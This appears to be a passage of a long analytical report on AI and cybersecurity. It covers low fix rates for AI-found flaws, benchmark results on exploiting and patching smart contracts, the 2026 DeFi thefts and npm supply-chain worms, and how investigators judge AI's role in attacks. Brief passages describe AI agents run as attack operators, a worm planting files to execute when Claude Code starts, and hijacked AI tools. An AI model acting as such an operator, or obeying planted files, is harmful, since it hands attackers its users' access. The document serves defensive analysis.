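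VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts fewer fixes than Anthropic does. Its critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the counts of fixes differ because VulnCheck used the status in the ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 includes every fix the company knows of, whether or not the maintainer answered the report.

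Maintainers had fixed either 4% or 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The higher figure is probably more accurate, but it still leaves seven out of eight unfixed. VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes it counted with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair because nobody had yet told the maintainers about most of those.

The trend is more worrying than the total. VulnCheck found that between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Some of this gap should close, because fixes come later than reports. But the share fixed was no better in November than in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 serious flaws (14%), according to longform.social. The two shares aren't quite comparable, because the May figure covers only serious flaws.

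Microsoft has done far better with its own products. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, it fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. Microsoft owns the code, pays the engineers and sends updates directly to customers' machines, while an open-source project may have one volunteer working in the evenings.

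### Why fixing is slower

A model that reads code can find flaws, and anyone with money can run a thousand copies of it. Most of the work of fixing a flaw still needs people. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide how serious it is, change the code without breaking anything else, test the change on every version in use, and release it, and then users have to install it.

Checking is Anthropic's current bottleneck. It had reported to maintainers only 1,862 of the about 6,000 flaws that the outside firms had confirmed. Some of the rest may be duplicates, but Anthropic admits that it lacks the capacity to report every flaw it knows to be real. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for them.

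When people send reports of software flaws without checking them, the software's maintainers have to do the checking. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service by early November, according to VulnCheck. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low severity. Since 26 October they have required reports of minor and medium flaws to be filed publicly, because of what they call an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves them time, but it lets attackers read those reports on the day they arrive.

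Models also seem to overrate the severity of what they find. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In April, by contrast, Anthropic's paid reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. Perhaps the reviewers judged the code by itself, as the model did, while the maintainers knew how people use it. If so, this is a small example of the context advantage, though the model lacked the knowledge that the maintainers had.

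Fixing the code is hard too, because a fix must stop the attack without blocking legitimate use. *CyberChainBench* tested this on smart contracts by replaying a real theft, which the fixed program had to block, and then genuine customers' transactions, which had to go through. Claude Opus 4.7 blocked the theft in 46.8% of cases, but only 21.3% of its fixes also kept the customers' transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but nearly all of its fixes also broke some genuine transactions, so it passed the full test in only 1.1% of cases.

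The agents had more information for fixing flaws than for any other task in that benchmark. They knew which function contained the flaw, its type and which transactions the thief had used. Yet the best overall model, GPT-5.5, scored 23.4% on fixing flaws, compared with 43.7% on exploiting them and 37.5% on finding them. The three tasks used different sets of cases, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the extra information doesn't make up for the difficulty of fixing flaws.

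*BountyBench*, by contrast, suggests that AI helps defenders more, since its agents completed fixes worth about two and a half times as much as the flaws they found. But that calculation leaves out the extra care needed to satisfy reviewers, which is much of what makes fixing slow.

A fix doesn't protect users until they install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. The industry's usual practice, which Anthropic follows, is to keep the details of a flaw private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner. The weeks after a fix are meant to give users time to update, but they help less now that a model can often work out the flaw from the fix and build an exploit in a day.

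Better checking seems to help a lot. Cornelißen's own small project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, each after a second check and with evidence the maintainer could follow. The projects have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the same care may not be possible with 38,000 reports. Still, the gap between 80% and 12% is so large that the choice of projects is unlikely to explain all of it.

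### Flaws that sit in a queue

A slow queue matters more if other people are looking for the same flaws. Garrity (2026) counted two duplicates among Anthropic's findings in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and more than 1,600 by November. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November review, thinks that the longer a finding stays in the queue, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the same flaw. But some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's models found twice, and some may reflect a clean-up of old records.

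If Garrity is right, different people with different tools do find the same flaws, which supports half of Martin's argument and undermines the other half. A defender who fixes a flaw is probably removing one that an attacker would have found. But an attacker is also likely to find the flaws that a defender has found and not fixed, so a defender with 4,000 open flaws is losing its head start on all of them.

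VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found, and attackers had so far exploited two. VulnCheck thinks this shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the programme is working, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers notice them. The count also leaves out flaws with no public record, where attacks would be hardest to detect.

### The DeFi thefts of April 2026

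Martin makes an exception for code that both attackers and defenders can read, such as DeFi code, where he expects a race between models. He had doubts about DeFi before AI was much of a factor. He told Roberts (2023) that smart contracts were barely five years old and that people were still building the basic security for them.

In April 2026, DeFi suffered 28 thefts, a record for one month. Two accounted for 91% of the money stolen, according to The Defiant. In *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency for companies and governments, puts the two thefts at $577 million and attributes both to North Korean groups.

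Drift Protocol, an exchange where people trade financial contracts, lost $285 million on 1 April. The attackers had posed as a trading firm for months, and their representatives had met Drift's employees in person. They persuaded members of the council that approves Drift's most sensitive changes to sign transactions in advance without understanding what they would do. Five days before the theft, Drift removed the delay that would have given people time to notice. The attackers had also invented a token and traded it to create a false price, and Drift's system accepted it as security for real money. The withdrawals took about 12 minutes.

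Kelp DAO lost $292 million on 18 April through a bridge, a program that moves assets between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that each transfer was real. The attackers corrupted the data the verifier read, and it approved a payout for a transfer that never happened. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent verifier would probably have stopped the theft.

The damage spread well beyond the two victims. The Kelp thieves used much of the money as security for loans on Aave, the largest DeFi lender, and worried customers withdrew about $9 billion from Aave in two days. The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026) reports that Drift had to close, and that a smaller project that had placed its users' money with Drift shut down for good.

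These thefts are a poor test of Martin's exception. Drift's attackers mainly deceived people, and Kelp's broke into computers and exploited badly chosen settings. Using a better model to check Drift's public code would not have revealed to the council members that the friendly trading firm was a fraud. The other 26 thefts that month might be a better test. They brought in about $57 million, or roughly $2.2 million each. But smaller thefts get much less investigation, so it is harder to learn how the thieves found a way in.

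### How firm the evidence of AI is

TRM Labs' own report says only that its analysts "have begun to speculate" that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Nick Carlsen, a TRM investigator and former FBI analyst, went further in an interview with Bloomberg, saying "I highly suspect" that the North Koreans used AI to engineer both thefts, according to The Star's reprint of the story, *AI-hacking threat pushes US$130bil crypto sector to the brink* (2026). The Next Web then stated as fact in a headline that AI had given the hackers their $600 million.

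Nobody has published direct evidence that the hackers used AI, such as a record of their requests to a model. Carlsen thinks they did because "this is all stuff North Korea never used to do." Other researchers told Bloomberg that they judge by how sophisticated an attack is and how hard the target would have been to find. They also see the sudden rise in thefts as a clear sign of AI.

This is weak evidence. A group that has stolen billions of dollars over nine years can learn new methods without AI, and Drift's attackers spent months on meetings, which AI would hardly have shortened. The number of thefts would also rise if more people took up hacking. AI may well have helped with routine research and writing, but the known facts about both thefts make sense without it.

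The evidence was not much firmer by November. After the theft from Binance, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) still reported what security experts "believe" about North Korea's use of AI.

### Who profits from flaws in smart contracts

Tests on smart contracts provide better evidence about the race Martin describes, because researchers control what the model knows. Anthropic's researchers found that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain thefts of 2025 by themselves, according to The Star. The amount the agents could have stolen was doubling every 1.3 months. It is clearly rising, but that rate can't continue for long, because the amount would grow about 600-fold in a year and the industry holds around $130 billion.

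In CyberChainBench's exploit test, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from copies of 200 contracts that thieves had robbed, for $2.39 each, or under $500 in total. A real thief couldn't expect such a return, because the test gave the model the faulty function and the type of flaw, and the model's training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts.

Each attempt to fix a contract cost $2.31, slightly less than an attempt to exploit one. Including failed attempts, a working fix cost about $10. The median theft in the benchmark was worth $49,000, so computing costs don't explain why defenders lose.

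Search costs can explain why nobody looks at some contracts. Xiao and colleagues paid $1,738 per find. At that price, a thief who keeps all the money breaks even on a flaw worth $1,738. If an honest researcher who reports the flaw receives a bounty of 10% of the money at risk, the researcher needs a flaw worth $17,380 to break even. Between those amounts, a thief has a financial reason to search but an honest outsider doesn't.

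A contract's owner is in a much better position than either of them, because the owner has to check only one contract while the thief has to search thousands. At the $1.22 per run that Xiao and colleagues paid, a hundred runs would cost $122, which almost any working project can afford. The problem therefore mainly concerns contracts that still hold money but that nobody maintains any more. DeFi has a lot of old code. According to DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Truebit, a DeFi project, lost $26 million through a contract more than five years old, and security researchers suspect that AI helped the thief find it, though this is also unconfirmed.

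*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) points out that defenders also have to check what a model reports. With smart contracts, they can test a reported exploit on a copy of the blockchain, as thieves do. If the exploit fails, a thief can try another contract, but a defender still needs to know whether the contract is safe, which a failed exploit doesn't prove.

The biggest disadvantage for DeFi's defenders is that they often can't fix a flaw. Of the 541 robbed contracts in CyberChainBench, only 153, or 28%, let their owners replace the code. The rest were permanent. An owner who discovers a flaw in a permanent contract can pause it, if the design allows that, or ask customers to withdraw their money, but asking them also alerts thieves that something is wrong. Robbed contracts may not be typical, but owners of permanent contracts are in a far worse position than Microsoft.

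*When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* presents a partial remedy called DeLLMGuard, which leaves a contract's source code public but makes it harder for an AI agent to piece together how the deployed contract works. It is meant to give DeFi some of the context advantage that private companies already have. Other people in the industry want circuit breakers, which pause withdrawals above a set amount. A circuit breaker can work even if nobody has found the flaw, and it might have saved much of Drift's money, since no human could have understood the theft and responded within 12 minutes.

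In April, finding a flaw and profiting from it were still fairly separate skills. The Star reports that two engineers at a16z, a venture capital firm, built an AI agent that "always found the vulnerability" in a DeFi program but couldn't fully design a profitable exploit. That gap favours defenders, who only need to find the flaw. The scores in CyberChainBench suggest that the gap was already narrowing by June.

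### Where the forecasts disagree

Martin thinks defenders have a temporary lead. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers will. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa, take a view closer to Martin's. In an open letter, they warn of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to The Daily Upside's *Act Now or Pay Later*.

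Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic think attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies release models carelessly, but they expect defenders to benefit more in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random data into other software to make it crash. When fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now among defenders' most important tools.

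The comparison with fuzzers is encouraging, but it overlooks that a fuzzer only finds crashes, and a person needs considerable skill to turn a crash into an attack. Recent models can do both. Anthropic's better argument is that developers will eventually use models to remove flaws before they release new code. That would avoid most of the delays in fixing flaws, because developers would not have to wait for users to update and attackers would have no published fix to study. It would help DeFi most, because a permanent contract cannot be changed after release, but it would not help code that is already in use.

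People who work on crypto thefts are gloomier. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, said in April that the industry had lost about $1.4 billion to hacks in a year and that he expected more as AI tools got cheaper, according to Yellow's *AI Is Making Crypto Hacks Cheaper Than Ever*. Losses have risen. North Korea alone has stolen $7.4 billion in 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, though the Binance theft accounts for most of it and the total doesn't show how much AI contributed. Carlsen thinks defence alone can't work against North Korea and that somebody should hack the thieves to take the money back. Both men work for firms that benefit from bad news about theft, because they sell protection against it or help trace it.

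Nearly all of them agree that models can find flaws and that attackers will get good models. They disagree about whether defenders will act in time on what they find. Martin almost takes for granted that defenders will, which is natural for someone with a large security team and the authority to change his own systems. Anthropic expects this to become true as developers change how they work. The crypto pessimists doubt it, because in their industry a single missed flaw can cost hundreds of millions of dollars that nobody can recover.

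They are also partly talking about different defenders. Martin is probably right about companies like his own, and Microsoft's October fixes show how much a company can do when it controls its code. The pessimists are probably right about DeFi contracts that nobody can change. Open-source software is in between, because its maintainers can fix their code but have fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic has reported. Companies like Coinbase depend on that code too.

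## Attacks through software that companies borrow

Few companies write all the code in their own programs. A programmer who needs to store data or fetch a web page usually downloads a library, a package of code that somebody has published for free. That library depends on other libraries, which depend on more, so someone who picks ten can end up with hundreds. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for security staff, gives the example of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. ESLint uses a library called file-entry-cache, which uses flat-cache, which uses keyv, so many companies run keyv without anyone there having chosen it.

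Programmers get libraries from public stores called registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Most programs automatically accept any new release whose version number marks it as compatible, according to research cited in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular library can therefore get code onto thousands of companies' machines within hours. In a supply chain attack, an attacker uses this route to spread harmful code. The companies' own machines fetch and run it, so the attacker doesn't have to break in.

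### Honest flaws and planted code

Martin moves from AI models that find hidden bugs in public code to supply chain attacks without distinguishing the two dangers. A hidden bug is a programmer's unintentional mistake, and an attacker has to find it, build an exploit and then reach a system that uses the library. In the kind of attack his remedies address, someone deliberately puts harmful code into a library. That code needs no exploit and often runs as soon as a victim installs the library.

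Honest flaws also last much longer than planted code. On npm, an honest flaw goes unfixed for an average of 4 years and 11 months, according to *Original Sin of npm* (2026). In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen logins, and half were online for 3.1 hours or less. The best protection against honest flaws is to install fixes quickly, but waiting a little before installing a new release protects best against planted code.

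Martin's evidence about AI is the OpenBSD bug, which was an accidental flaw. But his two remedies for borrowed software, version pinning and a cool-down period, help only against code that someone planted deliberately. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* makes the same point about waiting periods, saying that a library with an accidental flaw would pass any of them because nobody has noticed the flaw.

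Planting code mostly requires access to a maintainer's account, so skill at finding bugs helps an attacker less here. AI could still help by searching public projects for badly configured build systems, or by writing to maintainers and winning their trust. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, passes on a warning from the security team of the Rust programming language's package registry. Attackers were inviting owners of popular packages to video calls about a job or a contract and trying to get them to install something. The 2019 attackers took the same patient approach with Coinbase's staff.

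### The attack of March 2025

GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code, also runs automated jobs for them, such as testing each change. Programmers build these jobs partly from tools that other people publish. One such tool, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a change affects, and more than 23,000 projects used it in March 2025. That month an attacker replaced it with a version that copied passwords and access tokens (codes that programs use to log in) into the jobs' logs.

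The attacker first targeted Coinbase. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, the original investigation by Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes malicious code written specifically for agentkit, a public Coinbase project that lets AI agents make blockchain transactions. Researchers at another firm, Wiz, confirmed that Coinbase was the original target, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

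The attacker stole the first token from a volunteer on an unrelated project on 6 December 2024 and did not use it for three months. Coinbase's project began using changed-files on 7 March 2025. Four days later the attacker started moving from project to project until he could alter changed-files. Gil and colleagues suggest that he may have watched who was using the tool and waited for a valuable target.

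At 15:10 UTC on 14 March, agentkit ran the malicious version and leaked a token that allowed changes to the project's code. An outside researcher alerted Coinbase, and a maintainer removed the affected job 87 minutes after the leak. Twenty minutes after that, the attacker aimed the malicious code at every project that used the tool. StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, detected it the same day.

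Coinbase told the investigators that the attack had not damaged agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise* reports that elsewhere the attack exposed secrets from 218 projects. These were under 1% of the projects that used the tool, so the number of projects using a compromised tool is a poor guide to how much harm an attack does.

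The attacker is not known to have used AI, although the target was a project for AI agents. Preparation took months and the final stage took hours, much as in 2019. Faster software would have shortened only part of this, because the attacker had to wait for Coinbase to adopt the tool.

### The npm attacks of 2026

On 31 March 2026, an attacker who had taken over the lead maintainer's npm account published two malicious versions of axios, a library for exchanging data over the web. Axios had more than 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other packages depended on it, according to Datadog figures quoted by ReversingLabs. The malicious versions installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. They disappeared from npm within hours, according to *Dependency cooldowns*. AI again played no known part in the attack.

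*ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for StepSecurity, describes a larger attack that followed on 4 August. The attackers took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and used the project's release system to publish a malicious version at 09:35 UTC. It contained a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm stole logins from each machine that installed it and infected any other packages those logins allowed it to publish. It reached 444 packages in under four hours.

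The first public warning came 43 minutes after the poisoned version of keyv appeared, and npm went back to a clean version after about 100 minutes. At its normal rate of 153.7 million downloads a week, keyv would have been downloaded about 1.5 million times in those 100 minutes, but an unknown share of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

The usual way to check where an npm release comes from is a signed record, which projects can attach, of the code and build system that produced it. The lack of this record was a warning sign in the poisoned axios versions, but the poisoned keyv had a valid one because the project's real release system had built the attacker's code.

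The worm also targeted AI tools. It left files in victims' projects that would run it again when a developer started Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, or opened the project in a common code editor. Malware in an earlier attack had tried to use AI tools on victims' machines for reconnaissance, which *Dependency cooldowns* calls a first for supply chain attacks. Neither fact shows that AI helped the attackers prepare. ChainDrop suggests that ordinary automation can already produce the machine-speed attacks that Martin expects from AI, because a worm can copy itself without an AI model.

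### Whether such attacks have become "much more common"

These attacks are hard to count. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions in ChainDrop on the day of the attack. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)*, a government warning, gives more than 1,300 versions, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives more than 1,300 packages. The worm poisoned many versions of some packages, so TechRadar's figure may be a count of versions.

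Sonatype, which sells tools for checking borrowed software, publishes a running total of malicious packages. The total passed 845,000 in 2025, according to *eDySec* (2026), and 1.2 million by 2026, according to *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026). That is a rise of about 42%, but a running total can only go up, and this one includes packages that hardly anyone downloaded. Many attackers publish a package under a name that resembles a popular one and hope for typing mistakes, which is far less dangerous than taking over keyv. *eDySec* also reports that PyPI receives more than 500 malware reports a month, though reports become more frequent when more people look for malware.

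Santos-Grueiro's count is closer to what Martin had in mind, because it includes only established npm packages that had clean releases before the attack. Using malware warnings in GitHub's public database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 1,654 such packages. They came from only 33 incidents, an average of 50 packages each. If all of ChainDrop's packages met the criteria, that one morning would account for more than a quarter of the total, so a surge in any year's count can be the result of a single worm.

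The database is also incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) describes eight malicious packages, with 40,000 downloads in total, that came to light in October 2026. Public warnings had missed some of them.

Santos-Grueiro's 41 reconstructed releases come from 12 well-documented incidents. Five happened from 2018 to 2024, five in 2025 and two in March 2026. The incidents were selected from public write-ups, so they can't give a rate, but they suggest that serious attacks were already becoming more frequent well before Martin predicted that they "will become much more common". Six months with one very large worm are consistent with his prediction, but none of these counts provides a comparison of the months before and after his article, or links the rise to AI.

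### Version pinning

Developers usually pin versions with a lockfile, which lists the version of every library, including those that other libraries depend on. A company that built its software from a lockfile dated 3 August would not have installed the poisoned keyv the next day.

The drawback of pinning is that somebody has to decide on every update, and often nobody does. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, looked at 1,677 cases in which Java projects moved to a library version with a security fix. Java projects normally name an exact version of each library, so they are a good example of pinning in practice. The median project updated 85.6 days after the fix came out. The true figure is probably worse, since the study could count only projects that eventually updated.

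Dependabot, GitHub's free update bot, seems to help. Projects that set it up to propose every new version took a median of 10.4 days, compared with 110.6 days for projects that showed no sign of using it. Some of that difference may arise because better-run projects are more likely to set up the bot.

How well pinning works also depends on what a project pins. Coinbase's agentkit was set to use version 39 of changed-files. On GitHub, a version number is only a label, and the attacker moved that label to his own code. Gil and colleagues recommend pinning to a long fingerprint calculated from the code, which changes if anyone alters the code. A waiting period for new releases wouldn't have protected agentkit either, because the altered code appeared under an old version number.

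### A cool-down period

The idea of making developers wait before they use a new release predates the worry about AI. Tanaka and colleagues trace it to Renovate, an update tool that introduced a wait in 2019 because npm lets authors withdraw a package within 72 hours, and a sudden withdrawal could break other people's programs.

In 2025, security became the main reason for waiting. That November, the programmer William Woodruff argued for it after examining ten supply chain attacks. In eight of the attacks, the attackers had less than a week before the community noticed, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

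In Santos-Grueiro's sample, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. A three-day wait would have done as well as a seven-day one, because none of those 40 releases stayed online for more than 2.5 days. The remaining release has no known removal time.

The sample is biased in favour of waiting, because quickly discovered attacks are easier to document. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers behind the eight packages found in October had been publishing them since August 2023. A week's wait does little against malware that goes unnoticed for months or years. Attackers can also write code that does nothing harmful until the usual wait is over.

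Few projects delayed updates before this year's big attacks. Tanaka and colleagues checked 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot and found that only 135 (9%) had tried its cool-down setting by the end of April 2026, most of them choosing seven days. On 14 July, GitHub made a three-day wait the default, according to Willison's *dependency-cooldowns* (2026). That default probably matters more than advice, including Martin's, because most people never change default settings.

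### When the new release is a fix

Martin writes that steps like these "can go a very long way" against supply chain attacks, and the figures support that claim. He doesn't mention that waiting also delays security fixes.

A company with a strict seven-day wait in the spring of 2026 could not have installed the poisoned axios versions of 31 March until 7 April. They were long gone by then, so the wait would have protected the company from them completely. But the same rule would also have delayed security fixes. On 29 April, the maintainers of uuid, a library that generates identification numbers, fixed a security flaw in three older lines of the library. The company would have had to keep the flawed version until 6 May. For one of the three lines, the maintainers replaced the fix with a second release on 4 May, which the company could not have installed until 11 May.

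A model can now sometimes turn a published fix into an exploit within a day, so an attacker could have a working exploit six days before the company lets its developers install the fix. Santos-Grueiro doesn't report any attacks on the uuid flaw, so the week's delay may have done no harm, but the same delay could do a lot of harm if a library that faces the internet had a serious flaw.

For most projects, though, the seven-day wait adds little to the delay. It makes the median of 85.6 days about 8% longer, but it could lengthen the delay by two thirds for projects that let Dependabot propose every version. The conflict therefore mainly affects well-run teams, who update quickly and are also the most likely to follow Martin's advice. For a company that takes three months to install a fix, shortening that delay is a higher priority than avoiding the extra week.

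The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the wait, but an update tool can do this only if it can identify them. Hasan and colleagues found that in about 82% of cases, the fixed version came out before the flaw appeared in the US government's public database. *Original Sin of npm* gives a similar figure, about 83%, for npm. Hasan and colleagues also found that 43% of the fixes they studied contained no public information about the flaw. Until somebody lists the flaw, the tool can't distinguish such a release from any other update, so the wait applies.

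Projects mostly receive security fixes through routine updates. In a sample of 171 updates that brought in a fixed library, only 12 mentioned the flaw. The rest were routine maintenance, which a cool-down delays. Fixing a flaw without announcing it once gave users some protection, because few attackers would bother to study an unremarkable update. An AI model can read every update, so attackers may now learn of the flaw before users do.

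Attackers would also try to get their own releases exempted from the cooldown, as a commenter in the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* points out. Someone who controls a maintainer's account can describe a poisoned release as an urgent fix. It is safer to exempt only fixes for flaws that an independent database has listed, but then fixes for unlisted flaws have to wait.

Real fixes can look suspicious too. In July 2023, a maintainer of semver, a library with about a billion downloads a week, published a security fix by hand, without the signed record that earlier releases had. An optional check in pnpm, a tool for installing npm packages, still blocks this fix as a "possible package takeover", and Santos-Grueiro found 994 projects that had made an exception for it. Exceptions can be too broad, since a project that exempted every version of axios to get a genuine update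 would also have let in one of the attacker's versions.

A shorter wait seems the best compromise on this evidence. A wait of one to three days would have stopped 36 to 40 of the 41 malicious releases and would delay a fix by much less than a week. A company still needs a way for someone to read what changed in an urgent fix and approve it without waiting.

### Who looks first

Waiting to install a new release works only if somebody examines it in the meantime. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait are "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others", because less careful users install the release, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the attack might succeed a week later.

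The reply is that security companies usually find these attacks by scanning new releases, whether or not anyone has installed them. A commenter in a forum thread about *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* says that scanners, not victims, discovered two of the March 2026 attacks. ChainDrop fits this account, since StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the malicious releases within minutes of publication. In quad's thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, another commenter notes that these companies also have a selfish reason to keep looking, because finding an attack is good marketing.

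This answers most of the objection, but how well waiting protects companies then depends on how well the scanners work. Datadog Security Labs says that tools like its own can detect malicious packages only when they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026, npm's own malware scanning missed a worm in four releases, even though researchers had already documented it. An outside security firm caught it. In 2024, scanners also missed the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. A user running an early version of the Debian operating system found it after noticing that logins had become slow, and he would have noticed later if he had waited to install the new release.

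The thread's title proposes phased rollouts, in which a new release goes to a small share of users first. That would spread the risk more fairly than leaving it to whoever forgot to set a wait, but some users would still get the poisoned version on the first day. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues against relying on waits at all, though the company sells an alternative. Scanning releases before anyone can download them would be fairer still, and AI could help by reading every changed line in each one. But attackers could test their code against similar models first, so some poisoned releases would still get through.

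## What counts as an AI attack, and how many there have been

AI is not known to have helped prepare the big npm attacks of 2026, but journalists have described many other recent attacks as "AI-powered". The phrase can mean that a criminal used a chatbot to correct his spelling, or that a model broke into a company's systems without supervision. A count of AI attacks means little unless it's clear which of these it includes.

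### What the AI does in an attack

AI plays its smallest role when a person asks a model questions or has it draft a message, then carries out the attack himself. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers asking models to map out the finance and security staff of large companies. One attacker tried to find out exactly which computer a particular person used.

AI can also write an exploit or a malicious program that people then use without further help from the model. Google describes two such programs, used against organisations in Ukraine, that a model had padded with harmless code to disguise their purpose. In one, the padding included 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

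AI acts as an operator when it carries out steps of an attack itself, choosing each action based on the result of the last. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, did this on a small scale. It sent a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and tapped wherever the model's answer indicated. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a much larger case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An AI agent reportedly carried out most of a spying campaign, from exploring the victims' systems to copying out their data.

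Finally, AI can be the target. Companies give AI tools access to their email, code and records, so anyone who hijacks one gets that access too. An attacker can do this without any AI of their own, so this role isn't a higher degree of AI involvement than the other three. The roles can also overlap. Amazon found groups linked to China using AI agents to steal access keys for AI models, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The groups then used the stolen keys to run the agents as they searched for more keys.

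Some cases are hard to classify. One person broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 using Claude Code and ChatGPT. The models explored hundreds of servers and revised exploits, which makes them operators, but CSIS reports that the person directed every stage. Martin's argument depends less on the label than on how much time the attacker still had to spend on each victim.

### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

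The best evidence that an attacker used AI comes from the company that runs the model, because it can see what the attacker asked. Google saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. But each company sees only the use of models it runs, so this evidence will become rarer as attackers move to open-weight models, which they can run themselves.

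Investigators sometimes get into an attacker's own systems, which is nearly as good. More often they have only the code or network traffic the attacker left behind.

Code written by a model tends to be tidy and full of explanatory comments. Honest programmers now produce code like this too, and a criminal can have a model tidy up a program he devised himself. Signs of AI also don't show that a program works. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how researchers at VulnCheck review exploits posted on public websites. Fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known flaws, and polished AI descriptions with no exploit code are even more common. A count of AI exploits based on style would therefore include many that don't work.

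The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords as signs of an AI attack in network traffic. Speed alone is a poor sign because ordinary programs are fast too. Adapting after a failure is a better one, since a simple program usually repeats the same mistake. Some attackers have left the name of their AI tool in the traffic, though the FBI warns that they may change or fake such labels.

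The weakest evidence that an attack used AI is that it looks sophisticated or comes at a suspicious time. People blamed AI for the April DeFi thefts mainly on those grounds. In November, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at major banks all came within days of an FBI alert about an AI hacking tool. In *What is ARTEX?*, Stanton (2026) found no evidence linking any of these disruptions to the tool, and several had known technical causes.

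Investigators can also miss an attacker's use of AI. Google reports that attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, for research and for solving small problems. A criminal who gets advice from a chatbot leaves no trace of it on the victim's network, so any count based on victims' evidence will leave out most uses of AI.

### What was known when Martin wrote

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for clients, spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. Kutscher (2026) had already written in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

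The security firm CrowdStrike and Mandiant seem to disagree because they measured different things. CrowdStrike counted attacks by groups that use AI and found, in a figure cited by CSIS, that they rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. Mandiant asked whether AI caused the breach. If an employee clicks on a phishing email written by a model, CrowdStrike could correctly count an AI-enabled attack and Mandiant could correctly blame human failure.

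On 11 May 2026, eighteen days before Martin's article, Google reported that several well-known criminal groups had been planning to attack many victims at once with a zero-day exploit. It was the first zero-day exploit held by criminals or states that Google believed had been developed with AI.

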